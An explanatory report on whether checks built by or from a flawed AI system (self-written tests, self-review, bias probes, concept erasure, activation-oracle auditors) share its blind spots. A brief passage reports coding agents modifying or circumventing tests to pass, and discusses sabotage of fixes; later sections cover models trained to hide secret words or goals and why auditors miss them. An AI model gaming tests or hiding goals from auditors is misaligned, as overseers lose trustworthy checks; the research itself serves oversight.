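# Whether fixes built by a flawed system inherit its flaws

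## What it means for a fix to inherit a flaw

AI developers and their customers increasingly use AI models to check the work of AI models. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can write software, write the tests for it, review the result and repair whatever fails. This is cheap and often works, but a model that misinterprets something when doing the work can repeat the misinterpretation when checking it.

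Suppose a payment service includes a key in each payment request, so that if the connection drops and the customer presses the button again, the service recognises the key and does not charge twice. The written specification ties the key to the customer, but a model misreads it as tying the key to the login session and writes code that works that way. The model then writes a test that logs in, pays, logs out, logs in again, resends the same key, and expects a second payment. The code makes the second payment, so the test passes even though the customer has been charged twice. The test doesn't reveal the error because the model based both the code and the test on the same misreading.

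*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the general mechanism. A coding model, the builder, forms an interpretation Ŝ of a specification S. It derives both the program and the tests from Ŝ and keeps revising until the program passes. If Ŝ differs from S, the program and the tests can agree with each other while both disagree with S.

In their own experiment, though, this never happened. The builder produced correct programs in all 15 runs, including runs on a payment service with the rule about keys, but it failed to test the rule. When the researchers planted two faults that tied keys or page markers to the session, the builder's tests caught them in none of ten attempts. The same model, starting from a fresh conversation and writing new tests, caught them in six of ten. Sion and April trace the gap in the builder's tests to it choosing what to test "with the same attention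 that missed it".

In this report, a flaw is a systematic error in a system's beliefs, reasoning or goals that recurs in similar circumstances, unlike a random slip. A fix is anything meant to find or remove a flaw, such as a test, a self-review, a retraining method, a monitor or an outside audit. A fix inherits a flaw when a shared cause makes it fail on the same cases as the system it corrects, more often than the difficulty of those cases explains. A check's blind spot is the set of errors it systematically misses.

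### The parts of a model and of its checks

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. During training, a program shows the model examples or scores its attempts, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the results. The model's concepts form during training as patterns of internal activity, without anyone writing them in by hand. The pattern that encodes a given input or concept is called a representation. If a model represents two different things in almost the same way, a check that relies on those representations will have trouble telling them apart.

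Much of what developers want from a model has no answer key, so they need another way to score it. They can train a reward model to predict how highly people would rate an output, then use its scores to train another model. They can also use an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares outputs, often just by being prompted to do so. Both stand in for human judgment and can err in a consistent direction.

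It is hard to tell whether a fix removed an unknown flaw, so researchers sometimes build a model organism, a model they train to have a known flaw, much as biologists breed mice with a known disease. They also need a held-out evaluation, a test that played no part in designing or selecting the fix. For example, a coding model can revise its program until it passes every visible test, so a perfect score on those tests is little evidence that the program works.

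*TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades self-made fixes properly, and its results are encouraging. The agent wrote its own tests first, then revised the tests and the code together. Only each software project's original tests, which the agent never saw, determined whether it had succeeded. With this method, GPT-5-mini completed 78% of 455 functions, against 61% for a widely used coding agent running the same model. Two other models each gained more than six percentage points. The two agents differ in more than their tests, so the tests may not explain the whole gain, but a check that a model writes for itself clearly has some value.

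### The arithmetic of a missed error

Suppose a system errs on 10% of its cases and a check misses 10% of errors. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 go wrong, the check catches 90, and 10 get through, which is 1% of the total. In symbols:

P(uncaught error) = P(error) × P(miss | error)

The last term, the conditional miss rate, is the probability that the check misses an error given that the system made it. If a shared cause raises that rate to 60%, the system errs exactly as often as before, but 60 errors get through and the uncaught share is 6%. The check might still catch 90% of errors that somebody else planted, in which case its record on planted errors would not reveal the higher miss rate.

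If the check misses every error that comes from the shared cause and 10% of all the others, how common must the shared cause be to raise the overall miss rate from 10% to 60%? The proportion *s* of errors that come from it must satisfy *s* + 0.1(1 − *s*) = 0.6, so *s* is 5/9, or about 56%. Of 100 errors, about 56 come from the shared cause and all of them survive. About 4 of the 44 errors with other causes also survive.

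Running the check a second time barely helps. Even if the second run catches nine-tenths of the miscellaneous errors that the first missed, about 56 errors remain. A fix of this kind removes most of the miscellaneous errors but leaves the flaw, so the shared cause accounts for 56% of the errors that go in and 93% of those that come out.

Measured miss rates can be much higher than 60%. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten recent models review finished code, pairing each wrong program with a correct one for the same request. Seven of the models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong programs. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct programs, which also makes them useless as a gate. The tests that coding models wrote for their own work barely lowered the chance of a miss. At a 77% miss rate, review lowers a 10% error rate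 only to 7.7%. But the reviewers judged code written by all ten models, so these figures mostly measure how badly models judge finished code, whoever wrote it, and do not establish that fixes inherit flaws.

### Inheritance, difficulty and sabotage

Some cases are hard for every system, and that alone can make a system and its check fail together. Cuadron and Gupta also gave the ten models 280 chains of 20 programming requests, in which each request built on the code left by the previous ones. On the first attempt, all ten models failed the same 16% of chains, and all ten completed another 16%. If the models had failed independently, we would expect fewer than one chain of each kind. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the overlap to the difficulty of particular requests, because the stronger models completed more requests rather than different ones.

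A check can miss more of a system's errors than its average miss rate suggests if both do worse on hard cases, even when their failures have no shared cause. Suppose half of 1,000 cases are easy and half are hard. On the easy cases, the system errs 1% of the time and the check misses 1% of errors. On the hard cases, both figures are 19%. Both rates average 10% across the two groups, but 95 of the system's 100 errors are on hard cases, and the check misses about 18 of those. It therefore misses about 18% of all errors, rather than the 10% it would miss if every case were equally difficult.

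A study can separate the two explanations by keeping the cases fixed and changing only what the check shares with the system. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) come close to this in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty programs written by language models and, for each task, kept the fault that was hardest to expose. They then asked five models to write tests under two conditions. In the first, the conversation included the faulty program as the model's own earlier answer. In the second, the model saw only the task description in a new conversation. A fault counted as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Models detected about 14% of the faults in the first condition and 25% in the second.

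Difficulty cannot explain that difference, because the faults were the same. According to the researchers' analysis, neither the number of tests nor the amount of code they exercised can explain it. The conditional miss rates, 86% and 75%, are harder to interpret. The researchers deliberately chose subtle faults, which raises both rates. A fresh conversation does not remove a misconception in the model's weights, so some of the 75% may also reflect inheritance.

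Sometimes a lack of skill is a likelier explanation for a bad fix than an inherited flaw. *ExecCritic* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model from the Qwen family repaired software bugs with the help of generated tests. Tests by Qwen itself lowered the share of bugs it resolved from 61.2% to 57.3%, while tests by GPT-5.6 raised it to 65.3%. Qwen's tests may have repeated its own misreadings, or GPT-5.6 may simply write better tests. The comparison cannot settle which, because switching models changes both whether the tests share Qwen's misreadings and how skilled the test writer is.

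Missing information is another complication. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed a function that estimated a rate between known values by the wrong method for its field. In all five reviews it complained about a sorting assumption and declared the function correct. Claude caught ordinary bugs reliably, so carelessness is a poor explanation. The code was sound on its face, however, and nothing in it revealed which method the field uses, so a human reviewer from outside the field might well have passed it too. (Claude had also proposed the design of the experiment, as the paper admits, which is a small instance of the problem under study.)

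Sabotage differs from inheriting a flaw because it requires intent. A model that sabotages a fix weakens it on purpose, for example by writing a test that it can tell is useless. A model whose fix inherits a flaw may be doing its best. Coding agents sometimes fall in between. Sion and April cite research in which agents modified or circumvented tests that conflicted with the specification, which looks more like trying to pass the tests than misunderstanding the task. The distinction matters in practice because an honest but mistaken model can learn from being told that its fix failed, while a saboteur would already know. When Cuadron and Gupta responded to each failed request with a single message stating only that verification had failed, and allowed one round of repair, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%.

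### Correcting the action and correcting the assumption

In the 1970s, the organisational theorist Chris Argyris, working with Donald Schön, studied a version of this problem in human organisations. They distinguished two ways of responding to error. In single-loop learning, a person or organisation changes its actions but keeps its goals and assumptions. In double-loop learning, it also questions the goals and assumptions that led to those actions. The newsletter essay *the loop you keep closed* retells their example of a thermostat, which turns on the heat when a room falls below the set temperature. Questioning whether that temperature is right would be double-loop learning.

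A model that repairs its code until its own test passes is in the first loop. In the payment example, it could keep making repairs forever, each bringing the code closer to the wrong rule. To escape, it has to return to the specification and question its own interpretation. The agent that Yu and colleagues built can do this to some extent because it may rewrite a test as well as the code. Its tests did become more accurate over successive rounds, but the same model still decides whether to change the test or the code.

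Cuadron and Gupta told two models only that their answer was wrong, and repeated this after every failed repair. The share of mistakes that the models had repaired rose from 30% to between 54% and 59% over eight rounds, and most of the gain came early. Naming the failing tests once did as much as about three rounds of rejection. The name of a failing test gives a model a fact that may contradict its understanding of the task, whereas another rejection leaves it to search within that understanding.

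Rogers and Teehankee (2025), in *Misaligned from Within*, argue that language models have probably absorbed the human habit of avoiding the second loop. They start from a finding of Argyris's school that people often act on different principles from the ones they profess. Their concern is Model 1, a defensive style of reasoning that gets in the way of learning. Human writing is full of it, so a model trained on that writing would likely reproduce it. As evidence, they report a case study in which a language model acting as a human-resources consultant gave advice that sounded professional but steered the client away from the deeper problem. They also think developers could build models that help people practise Model 2, the more open alternative.

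One case study cannot show how common the habit is. The argument also fits some failures better than others. Defensiveness might explain why a consultant avoids an awkward question about management, but a coding model has nothing to defend when it misreads a rule about payment keys.

### How a flaw gets into a fix

A fix can inherit a flaw when the model's internal concept of something is wrong, because the model uses that concept both to do the work and to check it. An experiment in *Coding Triangle* (2025) found behavior consistent with this. When a model wrote the test inputs and correct solutions supplied the expected answers, the model's programs scored up to 5% better than on the official tests. When the model also supplied the expected answers, its programs scored up to 40% better. Much of the inflation therefore seems to come from the model's idea of the right answer, though even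 the tests with its own answers exposed some of its errors.

A fix can also inherit a flaw through the system's reasoning and attention, meaning what the system examines and treats as relevant. A check cannot catch an error in something it never examines. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents extended their own code in stages, and in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Existing code can also bias a check toward accepting what the code already does. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) found that agents read projects incompletely and took expected results from the code under test, though its reasoning records come from a single model. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), 8.51% of generated tests could expose a bug when the models worked from the repaired code,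 compared with 2.98% when they worked from the buggy code. Results for Llama 3 in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) suggest that models are less misled by their own faulty code than by other people's.

A fix can also inherit a flaw through the training signal, which is the scores or examples used to adjust a model's weights. If a reward model consistently overrates confident answers, training on its scores will produce more confident answers, and the same reward model will score the change as an improvement. Separately built models can share errors too, so buying the scores from another company doesn't guarantee that they are free of the flaw.

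The last way a fix can inherit a flaw is through the standard of success. A payment service can meet a specification that is itself wrong, and it will then pass even a flawless test. Sion and April do not claim that verification can close this gap between what people need and what the specification states. They leave that to a human, who has to approve in advance what the software must be shown to do.

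## Fixes built from the flawed model's own representations

Developers can also inspect or repair a model using its internal representations. When a language model processes text, each layer turns every word, or piece of a word, into a list of thousands of numbers called an activation. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Models often encode a concept as a direction in this space, and an activation lies further along that direction the more strongly the concept applies.

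To find the direction for hedging, for example, researchers collect sentences that hedge and matching sentences that don't. They average the activations of each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. Call the resulting vector d. For any activation v, the dot product v·d measures how far v lies along d. A developer who wants to monitor hedging can track that number, which makes d a simple probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from activations. Adding a multiple of d to v while the model runs should make it hedge more. To remove hedging, the developer replaces v with its projection:

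v′ = v − (v·d)d

The new activation has no component along d, so later steps that relied on d no longer have it.

Such fixes can work well. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested projection on five reward models. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure", and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge. Using projection to remove the hedging direction reduced the bias in every model without significantly lowering accuracy on a separate benchmark. The remaining preferences were useful, since the models still scored the direct answer higher on questions they ranked correctly but now scored the hedged one higher on questions they got wrong.

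Projection also reduced a bias against long answers that an earlier fix may have caused. Several of the newer reward models had this bias, apparently because their makers had curated the training data to stop them from favouring long answers.

But two biases were hard to remove, sycophancy (the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user) and a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that these features correlate with real quality and with each other in the training data, so removing one direction tends to redirect the bias. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports more success with sycophancy in chat models. Subtracting a bias's direction reduced the bias in five model families, and accuracy on versions of the questions without the biasing cue stayed between 94%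 and 98%. But subtracting a direction found for one bias only partly reduced another, so a developer has to know which bias to look for. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can make others worse.

None of this is possible if the model doesn't encode the flaw at all. Suppose the model that misread the rule about payment keys encodes "same customer" and "same login session" identically. The two groups of activations then have the same average, so subtracting one average from the other gives zero, and there is no direction to remove. A more sophisticated check would also fail. If f(x) is the activation the model produces for an input x, and f(x) = f(x′), then g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)) for every check g that uses only the activation. Any such check therefore returns the same result for a correct payment and a double charge.

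### A worked example of projection

Suppose a model represents each occupation with three numbers. The first measures how close the word is to "she" rather than "he". The second measures how close it is to care and office work rather than manual work, a distinction that correlates with gender in the training text. The third measures some other property.

| Word | Original | Without the he–she direction | Without the difference of averages |
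|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (1, 2, 3) | (0, 2, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |
| receptionist | (1, 2, −3) | (0, 2, −3) | (0, 0, −3) |
| mechanic | (−1, −2, 1) | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| carpenter | (−1, −2, −1) | (0, −2, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |

The he–she direction is d = (1, 0, 0). For "nurse", v·d = 1, so projection subtracts (1, 0, 0) and leaves (0, 2, 3). Gender bias measured along d is now zero. But the second number is still 2 for both words the text associates with women and −2 for both words it associates with men, so it separates the groups perfectly.

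We can do better by removing the whole difference between the groups' averages. That difference is (1, 2, 0) − (−1, −2, 0) = (2, 4, 0), which scales to d = (1, 2, 0)/√5. For "nurse", v·d = √5, so projection subtracts (1, 2, 0) and leaves (0, 0, 3). Both groups now average zero, but a simple rule still sorts all four words. If the third number is above 2 or below −2, the word belongs with "nurse" and "receptionist". The second projection also erased the difference between office and manual work, which a legitimate user might need.

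### Debiased word embeddings

Something similar to the third column of the table happened with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. They were common in language software before today's language models, and they absorbed gender stereotypes from their training text. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the he–she component from the vector of every word that was not gendered by definition. In 2018, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in one coordinate, which a user could then drop. Both groups measured bias along the gender direction, and by that measure both methods worked.

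Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for gender elsewhere in the vectors. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, leaving out words like "mother", and grouped their vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. On the original embeddings, the clusters matched the male-female split for 99.9% of the words. After Bolukbasi's fix, they still matched it for 92.5%. On Zhao's embeddings, they matched it for 85.6%, compared with 100% on ordinary embeddings trained on the same text.

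They also trained a classifier on the vectors of 1,000 biased words and asked it to predict the gender association of 4,000 others. Bolukbasi's fix lowered the classifier's accuracy from 98.3% to 88.9%, and Zhao's method lowered it only from 98.7% to 96.5%.

The reason is that the fixes left most distances between words almost unchanged. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Both teams had treated the gender direction, which was a good indicator of the bias, as the bias itself. They then used it to grade the result, so their test was not independent of the fix. The experiments show that gender was easy to recover, but not that a product built on these embeddings would discriminate. Still, Gonen and Goldberg point out that a program for screening résumés could learn to use this kind of cue.

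### Erasing every linear trace

Later methods use an algorithm to find the directions. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced Iterative Nullspace Projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict gender, projects out the direction it used, trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats. A linear classifier multiplies each number in its input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. After 35 rounds on word embeddings, the accuracy of linear classifiers fell from 100% to 49.3%.

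Removing ten of the learned directions cut accuracy at predicting gender to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked ones, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", left it at 80.7%. In this case, a fix drawn from the model's own representation worked better than one based on people's idea of where the bias lay. But a small neural network, which can use nonlinear patterns, still recovered gender 85% of the time. A different kind of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance, so how successful the erasure appears depends on which classifier is used to test it.

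*LEACE* (2023) proved that linear erasure succeeds, meaning no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, exactly when every group has the same average activation. The method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest edit that achieves this. On the four occupations above, it would produce the last column of the table. The guarantee covers average loss under the convex scoring rules that developers normally use to train linear classifiers. A hand-picked cut-off could still do better than a constant guess, and so could a nonlinear rule like the one that sorted the four words.

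Even a linear classifier can bring back much of the bias that erasure removes. The LEACE paper erased gender from the activations that BERT, an older language model, produced for short biographies, and then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. Before erasure, the rates at which the classifier correctly identified men's and women's professions differed by 0.198 on average. Erasure cut the gap to 0.084 and lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the classifier to the edited activations raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement.

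This can happen because the guarantee applies to all the biographies together, so a linear trace of gender can survive among the nurses or among the surgeons. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that such a trace is sometimes unavoidable. In one of its examples, which concerns chest X-rays, a hospital wants to share activations that reveal whether a patient has a collapsed lung but not whether the patient has a chest tube. The two tend to occur together.

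Suppose an eraser leaves no linear trace of the tube among patients with a collapsed lung, and none among patients without one. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average activations of those two groups. Let π₁ be the share of patients with a tube who have a collapsed lung, and π₀ the share among patients without a tube. The average activations of patients with and without a tube then differ by

(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀)

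Erasing the tube across all patients requires this to be zero. Since π₁ and π₀ differ, m₁ must equal m₀, which also removes the linear trace of the diagnosis. The hospital can keep the trace of the diagnosis only if it leaves some trace of the tube, either overall or within the two groups.

He and colleagues found leftover traces of this kind in all four general image models on which they tested LEACE. Their own method, which erases the tube separately within each diagnosis, recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. The experiments used image models, but the algebra holds for any vectors. It would also apply to a reward model in which flattery and real helpfulness tend to occur together. Fein and colleagues give a similar explanation for why sycophancy persists.

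Nonlinear erasers remove more of a concept than linear ones, but with weaker guarantees. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that a suitable classifier could still partly recover the concept after earlier nonlinear methods. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that recovery gets harder as the eraser keeps fewer dimensions, which also leaves less room for other information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a nonlinear method with a proof that holds only under stated conditions. The LEACE researchers doubt that an eraser can block every nonlinear classifier without wrecking the representation, unless its designers know in detail how the data arose.

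### Auditors built from the audited model

Erasure requires someone to identify the flaw first. To look for unknown flaws, researchers have trained language models to answer questions about a model's activations in plain English. Pan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as LatentQA. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained a more general version on about a million examples of describing a model's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicting nearby words.

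An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under audit. The auditor runs the original model on a prompt, records its activations, and adds them to the copy's own activations at placeholder positions in a new prompt. The new prompt also contains a question, such as what word the original model is hiding. Because the copy starts with the same weights, it already represents information the same way and mainly has to learn to describe those representations in words. Training an oracle for a model with eight billion weights took only ten hours on one high-end chip.

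Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on model organisms, some of which had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, they scored 59% against 52%. They were about as good as an existing method at identifying models that had learned to give, for example, risky financial advice. The researchers also report that oracles often guess wrong and give an answer even when they have little basis for one.

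In all these tests, the oracle had learned from the original model, before anyone planted the secret. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tested what happens when the oracle learns from the flawed model instead. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained several oracles from the same starting weights and on the same tasks, changing only which model supplied the activations.

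The oracle trained on the "leaf" model had trouble identifying that model's hidden word. Among models trained purely to give hints about their word, oracles that had learned from the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles that had learned from a model hiding a different word and 35% for those that had learned from a model hiding the same word.

The hidden words were the same, so difficulty can't explain the drop from 71% to 35%. The information was also still present, since a probe could find the word in the oracle's own activations. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle tended to miss "leaf" while giving "moon" a much higher probability. The oracle probably learned to ignore the hidden word because it left a trace throughout the training activations but was irrelevant to the training questions. This is a very clear case of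 inheritance, but it comes from one small model and five planted words, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their hidden word.

The obvious precaution is to train the oracle on a version of the model from before the flaw. This works if the flaw came from later training and a clean version is available. If the flaw dates from the model's original training, no clean version exists, and the oracle would learn from activations that carry the flaw throughout. Even a clean version differs from the model being audited. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used an oracle alongside a probe, as a second check on models with planted hidden goals. The oracle was trained on the original model, so the altered models' activations differed slightly from those it had learned from.

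Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues, who found that models explain their own internals better than a different model does. An auditor built on a different model would therefore be somewhat less accurate. It might notice flaws that an auditor built on the same model misses, but separately built models sometimes develop similar representations, so it could also miss them.

Newer oracles take in more of the model, but that doesn't address the blind spot. The oracle in *Telling FIBS* used activations from all 64 layers. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes the same family of oracles, which are trained mostly to describe users and predict text, with no labelled examples of flaws. Oracles are also hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and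 answer from that, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it found anything hidden. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. In *AuditBench* (2026), the auditing agent receives five separate answers for each position in the text. This helps with random errors, but all five come from the same weights and can share a blind spot.

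### When a shared representation is harmless

A fix can safely use the flawed model's representation if the model encodes the flaw separately from whatever developers want to keep, and if someone outside the model supplies the labels. The hedging fix met both conditions. The reward models clearly distinguished hedged answers from unhedged ones, and removing the difference did little damage. The researchers defined the flaw themselves by writing the contrasting sentences.

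It can be hard to tell whether a model encodes a flaw. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, describe an auditor who uses a probe to look for gender information. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random male–female pair of texts correctly, so guessing would score 0.5. The same probe on the same model scores 1.0 on pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but 0.70 on realistic text, where seven in ten sentences don't mention gender.

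Even a perfect probe couldn't do much better. In 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7), neither sentence has a gender marker and the probe can only guess, so its best possible score is about 0.51 + 0.49/2 = 0.755. With sparser markers and a sample of a hundred sentences, the score drops to 0.55, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Hai and Li confirmed the pattern on six open language models. They also derived a threshold below which a failed probe provides no information about the model, since the auditor may simply have too little data. To handle half the share of marked sentences, an audit needs four times as many sentences.

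Labels from outside the model are easy to overlook because algorithms can generate labels so easily. When Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word embeddings, they chose their training words by how far each one lay along the he–she direction. The biased embeddings therefore helped define the bias to be removed, and any bias that this direction missed was less likely to enter the training data. Afterwards, a measure of bias based on each profession's neighbouring words still correlated at 0.734 with the original bias, down from 0.852. In their experiment on biographies, where the gender labels came with the data, the gap between men and women fell by about half with BERT, from 0.184 to 0.095, but the profession classifier's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

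## Shared reasoning and shared attention when a model reviews its own work

Most people who use language models never see the model's activations, and they check an answer by asking the model to look at it again. In this kind of self-review, the model usually writes a draft, critiques it, and then revises it based on the critique. A program can run these steps without a human and repeat them until the model reports no more problems.

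Suppose a model is asked to count the prices in the list 3, 7, 9 that are at most 7. The right answer is 2, but the model reads "at most 7" as "below 7" and drafts the answer 1. For the critique, it goes through the list again, finds that only 3 is below 7, and so keeps the answer 1 in its revision. Recounting doesn't check what "at most" means, though it might well have caught the mistake if the model had simply overlooked the 3, because a second count can come out differently.

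When a model critiques its own draft, the critique comes from the same weights as the draft, and the draft also influences it directly. A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and each depends on all the text before it. Konstantinou and colleagues point out that an error in the draft therefore becomes part of the input for everything the model writes afterwards. The chat format adds another connection by labelling the draft as the model's own output. Researchers can break these connections one at a time by starting a new conversation without the draft, pasting the draft into a user's message to change its label, or having a model with different weights review it.

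### Whether a second look helps

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models were poor at correcting their own reasoning without oracle labels, which show whether each answer is right. Researchers call self-review without such outside help "intrinsic self-correction".

Oracle labels can make self-review look much better even when the reviewer's skill stays the same. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. On review, it corrects 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. It gains 6 answers and loses 7, so it ends with 69. With oracle labels, the model revises only the 30 wrong answers. It still gains 6 but spoils none, so it ends with 76.

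More generally, let *a* be the share of drafts that are right, *c* the rate at which review corrects wrong drafts, and *s* the rate at which it spoils right ones. Review helps only if

c(1 − a) > s·a

For self-review to raise its accuracy, a model that is right 70% of the time must correct its wrong answers at more than 2.3 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 90% accuracy, the ratio must exceed nine. The same tendency to change answers can therefore help a weak model but harm a strong one.

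Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, looked for the causes of these failures in models including ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek, using one simple task and three complex ones. Self-correction made the models waver on both their intermediate and final answers. It also introduced a bias from the prompt on simple factual questions, and on complex tasks the models made errors that resembled human cognitive biases.

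Zhang and colleagues offer two remedies: repeating the question and fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) on a few examples. Repeating a question gives the model no new facts, so if it improves the answer, the model must already have had some of the knowledge it needed.

### The same error in the model's text and in the user's

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models that fail to correct an error lack the knowledge to do so or have it and don't use it. He put the same error either in the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model answered with a new reply. For example, when a model's own reply gave 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, the model stopped there without correcting it. When the user made the same claim, the model objected and gave the right answer.

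The errors came from three sets of problems. The first had 286 trivial tasks like the sum above. For the second, Tsui used GPT-4.1 to insert reasoning errors into 1,313 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The third had 448 solutions with errors that language models had actually made. Tsui then measured how often each model reached the right final answer despite the error, and defined the blind spot as

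1 − P(correct | error in the model's reply) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

A score of 0 means that the model does equally well in both conditions, and 1 means that it never recovers from an error in its own reply. If it never recovers from the user's errors either, Tsui sets the score to 0. One model reached the right answer on 90.6% of the trivial tasks when the error was the user's and on 46.2% when the error was in its own reply, so its score was 1 − 0.462/0.906, or 0.49.

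Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Two commercial models of the time also had large blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Missing knowledge can't explain these blind spots, because the models often corrected the same error on the same question when it came from the user.

Tsui's explanation is that the models were trained on few examples of people correcting themselves. He counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in the example answers that developers use for training. In five ordinary collections, the typical answer contained none. In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so the answers rarely show a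 writer noticing a mistake and correcting it.

Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. Tsui then fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, while all three test sets were mainly mathematical or trivial, so the model had probably learned a general habit of going back over its work.

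Tsui also found evidence of the effect in the activations of two small models. He averaged the difference between a model's activations when an error was in its own reply and when the error was in the user's message. This gave a direction like the ones for hedging and gender. Subtracting that direction while a model processed its own error made it correct itself more often, whereas a random direction generally had little effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so there are apparently at least two ways to trigger self-correction.

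Somebody else inserted the errors in the main experiment, so they did not come from the model's own misconceptions. To test models on real mistakes, Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them into a user's message. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they had been able to correct at least that share but had not done so. The rest are ambiguous, because the problem may be too hard for the model or the model may still have the misconception that produced the error.

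Every problem in the benchmark also contains an error, so a model that doubted everything it wrote would have an advantage. In ordinary use most drafts may be right, and a prompt like "Wait" could then cause the wavering that Zhang and colleagues describe. The prompt's value depends on how often it leads the model to change a right answer to a wrong one, which the blind spot doesn't measure.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better on errors in their own replies. The difference has little to do with knowledge, since Qwen3-14B can run with or without extended reasoning on the same weights. It reached the right answer on 11.7% of the problems without extended reasoning, 84.3% with it, and 86.8% without it when "Wait" was added. But one small model trained on the output of a reasoning model still had the blind spot of 0.49 from the worked example, so training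 on corrections doesn't always remove the problem.

### Errors of omission

A reviewer who is ready to correct mistakes still has to notice them. A false statement is much easier to notice than a missing step because the statement is there on the page.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of error. GPT-4V, a model that takes images as well as text, explained whether the behaviour in illustrated scenarios was morally acceptable. The researchers took sound explanations and removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction, or added an invented detail. Each of 800 people read one explanation, either altered or sound, and said whether its reasoning contained an error. Six newer models did the same task. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers collected five separate verdicts from a model on each of 50 explanations per type.

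| Error in the explanation | People who noticed | Detection rates of the six models | Correct verdicts in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 39.4% | 30–68% | 28.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% | 100% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% | 95.6% |

People also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so the 39.4% for missing steps includes some guessing.

Park and colleagues describe the detection of omissions as unstable because the five verdicts could differ, but the follow-up also shows a lot of consistency. If each verdict had an independent 28.4% chance of catching each omission, about 81% of the omissions (1 − 0.716⁵) would have been caught at least once, but only 42% were. The model missed the other 58% all five times, so asking again would have been a poor way to find them. Some omissions are doubtless harder to spot than others, which could produce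 this pattern without any shared misconception.

Telling the model what to look for helped far more. With a general question about errors, it caught 31% of the omissions. With a list of error types that included omissions, it caught 79%. It raised a false alarm on 20% of the sound explanations in both cases. The model could evidently recognise most of the missing steps but often didn't check for them unless told to. A prompt focused on omissions raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%.

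The weakness matters because models often leave things out. When Park and colleagues collected ordinary explanations from the six models, omissions were the most common error, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of explanations. GPT-5.2 made the classifications, and human reviewers agreed with 92% of the sample they checked. Since both people and models tend to overlook omissions, the true share may be higher.

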